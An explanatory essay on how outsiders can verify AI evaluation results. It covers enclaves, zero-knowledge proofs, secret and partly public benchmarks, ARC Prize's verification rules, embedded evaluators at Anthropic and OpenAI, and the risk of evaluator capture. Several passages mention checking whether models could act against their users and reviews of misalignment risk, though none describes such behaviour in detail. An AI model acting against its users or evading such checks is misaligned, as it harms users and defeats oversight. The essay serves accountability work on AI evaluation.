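The simplest solution is a trusted intermediary that receives both the model and the test questions and reports only the result. NIST tests face recognition in roughly this way, running vendors' algorithms on images that the vendors never see. This needs no new technology, but an AI company would have to give an outside organization a copy of its model, its most valuable file.

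A secure enclave could replace the intermediary. It is an isolated part of a processor whose contents even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read. A test would work like this:

1. Both sides agree on a program that runs the questions, grades the answers and outputs only a score.
2. The enclave loads the program, and the chip signs a hash of it, so that both sides can confirm it is the one they agreed on.
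3. The company encrypts its weights and the team encrypts its questions, using keys that only the enclave can unlock.
4. The enclave decrypts both, runs the test, releases the score and erases everything else.

Both sides still have to trust the chip's manufacturer and check the program for leaks. Neither can read the transcripts, so a broken container or a faulty grader would be very hard to find.

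Andrew Trask and colleagues demonstrated an enclave evaluation in 2024. Bucknall and colleagues describe it as an early proof of concept that could only run a benchmark and that revealed the model's architecture to the evaluator. They give no figure for its cost. Testing a coding agent would be harder because the agent also needs containers and runs hundreds of commands.

Zero-knowledge proofs would stop a company from secretly substituting another model. The company first publishes a commitment, a short code that ties it to one set of weights without revealing them. It can then prove that those weights produced a particular answer, and anyone can check the proof without seeing the weights. This would not protect the evaluator's questions, since the model's owner sees the whole audit in both of the auditing schemes that Bucknall and colleagues examined. They knew of no method for proving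 that a developer is not logging those questions.

These proofs also take minutes each, even for a small model. If an agent calls the model 100 times on each of 500 problems, and each proof takes five minutes, proving every call would take almost six months on one machine. The team could instead demand proofs for a random sample of the calls. If the company had used another model for 5% of the calls, a sample of 60 would include at least one of them about 95% of the time.

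### Arguments for and against secret questions

Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* that evaluators should treat a test as leaked as soon as someone posts it online or sends it to a model over the internet. Most of the researchers work at Kaggle, a Google subsidiary that runs machine learning competitions. They found that every major language model they tried had learned the contents of standard Kaggle test sets in detail. They recommend putting protection from leaks ahead of reproducibility when evaluators can't have both.

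Kaggle researchers recommend replacing fixed benchmarks with procedures that others can repeat with new questions. In the Konwinski Prize, for example, the organizers freeze the submitted models for three months and then test them on software issues collected in the meantime, so no model can have trained on those issues. The recommendation favors Kaggle's business, but the reasoning doesn't depend on that. A larger limitation is that the organizers need a copy of each model, which the leading developers are unlikely to provide.

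New questions also make it harder to tell whether two results agree. The agent in the earlier worked example solves 60% of its problems. If two teams each average five runs on the same 500 problems, the difference between their averages has a standard error of 0.9 points. If each team draws its own 500 problems, the standard error rises to about 2.5 points, because one set may happen to be easier. A real gap of 3 points would then often go undetected.

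The main objection to secret tests is that outsiders can't inspect them for errors. OpenAI found the broken tasks in SWE-bench Pro because it could read them. *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, by Truong, Wang and colleagues, discusses Scale AI's private leaderboards, where researchers can't verify the results or analyze errors on particular questions. Scale AI also supplies training data to AI developers, so the data it sells may resemble its tests.

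Kaggle's own history supports the critics. In a competition to detect simulated alien signals in radio data, competitors discovered that the files' timestamps revealed the answers. Sculley and colleagues report many such mistakes by careful organizers and credit the large number of competing teams with finding leaks quickly. Only the makers and a few reviewers can look for faults in a fully secret test.

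### Partial disclosure

Truong and colleagues, mostly at Stanford University, propose keeping a benchmark's content secret but publishing its design, which covers what the benchmark is supposed to measure and the evidence that it does. They follow the example of the SAT, an American college admissions test. Its owner keeps current questions secret but publishes the test's specifications and studies of how well scores predict college grades.

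Their definition of content includes the rule for matching answers to the key, so the grader would be secret too. That seems like a mistake for tests of agents, where graders often cause false scores. A tester could publish the grading code and hide only the questions and answers, although for coding problems the code that tests a solution is often the answer key.

Test developers can also publish some of the questions. Sculley and colleagues give the example of FACTS Grounding, which makes half of its test set public. A model that does much better on the public half may have trained on it. If the split is random, reviewers who find faults in 8% of the public questions can also expect faults in a similar share of the hidden ones.

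Maintainers can keep a test private at first and release it later, so outsiders eventually see all of it. LiveBench, which takes questions from recent news and papers, keeps its newest questions private and can publish older ones. Outsiders may find an error only after people have relied on the scores, but the maintainers can regrade the models' answers if they saved them.

A private test could also be split among several organizations so that their results can be compared. Suppose three organizations each hold 200 problems drawn at random from the same pool, and a model scores 60%, 61% and 78% on the three sets. Chance would rarely produce a gap of 17 points, so the third organization's problems may have leaked, or its setup may differ. The disadvantage is that more organizations have to keep problems secret, although each can leak only its own share.

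### How ARC Prize verifies a score

ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that tests AI systems on puzzles and games, combines several of these methods. In ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC Prize Verified*, the tasks fall into three groups:

- *Public* tasks are open to everyone.
- *Semi-private* tasks are for testing commercial models, so the foundation has to send them to the developers' servers. It requires zero data retention but accepts that some may leak over time.
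- *Private* tasks are for the foundation's own competition, and only a few trusted people can see them.

The foundation compares an outside team's results on the public and semi-private tasks before it verifies the team's score. The two scores must be within 10 percentage points of each other on ARC-AGI-1, 3 points on ARC-AGI-2 and 15 points on ARC-AGI-3. The limits differ because the gap in difficulty between the two sets varies by version.

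The foundation also tracks the gap between public and semi-private scores over time, and treats a narrowing gap as a possible sign that the semi-private tasks have leaked. That makes sense for ARC-AGI-1, where the public tasks are easier, so a leak would raise the lower score. On ARC-AGI-3 the public tasks are harder, so a leak would raise the semi-private score, which is already higher, and widen the gap. The gap also shrinks when a model gets nearly everything right, with or without a leak.

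Outside teams that want a verified score have to publish their full solution, which must run from a single notebook and finish within 12 hours. The foundation replaces the data with its semi-private tasks and runs the notebook itself. It spends at most $10,000 on a run and reimburses up to $2,500 for a verified high score. It publishes results for new models within 30 days of their release. AI companies are among its donors, but under its policy sponsors cannot see the hidden tasks or delay results. Three academics review the policy but not each result.

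A second team can use the foundation's open-source code to repeat the public part of a test. It can't repeat the semi-private part, and the foundation does only one run, so nobody learns how much the score would vary. Publishing the average of three runs on the semi-private tasks would fix this without revealing the tasks, but it would cost three times as much.

### Evaluators who work inside the company

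The other approach is to have outside testers work inside the company. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model come too late, because a model can cause harm inside the company long before its release. Evaluators also need to see the company's procedures, such as how it monitors its agents. Apollo sells this kind of expertise, but its point about timing applies to any claim about an internal model.

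On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that a team from METR had begun to receive employee-like access. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. The table compares METR's terms at Anthropic with those that Apollo and Transluce have described at OpenAI.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo and Transluce at OpenAI |
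|---|---|---|
| Access | Six people with employee-like access | Six people from Apollo for four months; a Transluce team for six weeks; OpenAI sets the limits |
| Who may publish | METR, with no veto by Anthropic | Each assessor, but Transluce may not publish results about internal-only models |
| Redaction and delay | Anthropic can require redactions, and METR can disclose that it did | OpenAI can ask for redactions and delays, and the assessors can explain how redactions affected their conclusions |
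| Who pays | Anthropic supplies equipment and workspace; its criteria rule out evaluators that depend on it financially | Transluce takes no payment; OpenAI covers its computing, devices and workspace |
| Can a second team repeat the work? | Only if Anthropic grants the same access | Only if OpenAI grants the same access |

Some of the details about Anthropic come from Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). The details about OpenAI come from Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

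In its first results, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR lists the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers can see where evidence is missing but can't evaluate it.

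METR publicly disagreed with part of Anthropic's risk assessment. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Outsiders could not have learned from Anthropic's report alone that the evidence allows more than one reading.

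Anthropic removed nothing from an earlier METR review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), although the terms were worse and allowed the company to veto the whole text. The reviewers had seen only Anthropic's internal report. Evaluators with deeper access see more material that the company wants to keep secret, so the number of redactions is a poor measure of openness.

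OpenAI's terms are tighter in some respects. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. However, OpenAI can't request a redaction just because a finding is unfavorable. Mowshowitz welcomes the program but says it falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's Sam Altman had pledged in September, and Transluce agrees that it doesn't have that level of access. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, so its work is closer to consulting than to an outside check.

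Limited access can leave a question unanswered. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that by December 4, Apollo was saying OpenAI had narrowed the pilot. Apollo may therefore be unable to determine whether the models can act against their users. If an evaluator with limited access finds nothing, readers need to know what it was not allowed to examine.

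None of these arrangements is a reproduction. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes the closest thing to a standard procedure, a single exercise in which METR assessed internal agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. This makes the four assessments easier to compare, but METR did all of them and could have made the same mistake each time. A company could allow a real check by archiving the model, the transcripts and the unredacted report, and later giving a second evaluator access to them.

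### Verifying a proof without the model

Some outputs can be checked without access to the model. On December 2, 2026, Anthropic posted a five-page paper that settles the invariant subspace problem, a question about infinite-dimensional spaces that had been open for decades. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, 2026) reports that an unreleased Claude model found the argument and that a formal version passed computer proof checkers. A proof checker is a program that tests whether every step follows from the axioms and the earlier steps. After making sure that the formal statement expresses the right problem, anyone with the formal proof can run a checker on it, regardless of who or what wrote the proof.

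The proof establishes that Anthropic's model, with whatever help it had, found a solution at least once. It doesn't show how often the model would succeed on problems of this kind. If a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one success in *N* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ

A model that succeeds on average once in 1,000 attempts has a 63% chance of finding at least one proof in that many attempts. A model that succeeds half the time will probably need only one or two. Both can produce the same valid proof, but the first model would fail on almost every attempt, so it would be far more expensive to use.

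*The Refutability Gap* (Mossel, 2026) lists what readers need to judge claims that a language model can reason or discover things. Failed attempts usually stay unpublished, which makes the model look more reliable than it is. Without the full transcript, readers can't tell how much of the idea came from the people writing the prompts. The answer may also have been in the training data, perhaps in another language. This is less of a concern for a famous problem that specialists had failed to solve for decades, though the model may still have combined published ideas.

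Mossel would require developers to publish the training algorithm, the training data with a tool for searching it, the model and every transcript. Developers who claim that AI makes scientists more productive should also list the people involved, their effort and the main resources used. Leading developers are very unlikely to accept all of this, and a strict rule would exclude almost every result from a closed model. A shorter disclosure would answer most of the questions if it stated how many problems the company tried, how many attempts and how much computing the model used, and what people contributed.

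An outside team could also measure the success rate without access to the model. It would choose 50 open problems, give them to the company on a fixed date with an agreed budget, and run a proof checker on the proofs the company returned. The problems would not need to stay secret once the test began. An observer inside the company would still have to confirm which model produced the proofs and whether anyone helped.

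### Should an outside body do the measuring?

Some critics want an outside body, instead of the company, to run all the tests reported at a model's release. The company would give this body access to the model at least a week before release. The body would run the usual benchmarks under standard conditions, and perhaps also in the company's own harness, then publish the results on release day.

Supporters compare this with Euro NCAP, which has published crash-test ratings for new cars since 1997. Manufacturers take part voluntarily. At first they complained that the tests were too severe for any car to get the top rating, but a Volvo got it five months later. Euro NCAP has changed its tests many times and marks ratings from different periods as not comparable, much as Terminal-Bench does with version numbers.

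Car crash testing is a good comparison for standard test conditions, but a weaker one for secrecy. A crash tester has the whole car and can take it apart afterward. An AI tester usually has only an endpoint that the developer controls, so the tester needs some assurance that the model being tested is the one customers will get. Test questions can also be stored and enter the training data for a later model, which has no equivalent in crash testing.

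Testing on ordinary benchmarks would be affordable for a leading developer but expensive for a nonprofit that tests dozens of models. At ARC Prize's limit of $10,000 per run, five runs on each of ten benchmarks would cost $500,000 per model. Someone other than the tester would probably have to pay, and if the companies pay, the tester has a reason to keep them happy. A common fund with contributions from companies, governments and donors would reduce that pressure, especially if it didn't depend on any single contributor.

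Security becomes a bigger concern as outside testers get deeper access. A body that only sends questions to an endpoint never holds the weights, but one that stores unreleased models, or questions about building weapons, would be a target for thieves. Bucknall and colleagues warn that a badly written legal requirement for outside tests could seriously weaken the security of the models. Under voluntary agreements, by contrast, the developer has the advantage because it can refuse to take part if it dislikes an evaluator's terms.

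The remaining risk is capture, in which a body comes to serve the companies it is supposed to check. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic, and that it depends entirely on the company's permission. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research center with some of them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared embedded evaluators with the supervisors who work inside banks, but bank supervisors have legal powers that METR lacks.

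Gyges wrote this in September, before METR publicly questioned Anthropic's judgment about the early warning threshold. That disagreement is evidence against complete capture, but METR still agreed that the risk was low, so the case doesn't show what happens when an evaluator's findings would stop a release. Rules on conflicts of interest would help, as would a second evaluator that the company did not choose. Neither would prevent a company from ending an evaluator's access. Preventing that would take a law or a contract that the company cannot cancel on its own.

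The case for having an outside body check benchmark scores is already fairly strong. The work is routine, it can use ordinary endpoints, and several organizations could do it in parallel so that one faulty setup would not affect every published score. Claims about internal models are harder for outsiders to check, because the evidence includes training records and staff discussions that companies will not release. For those claims, the best option now is probably evaluators embedded in the company with a protected right to publish.
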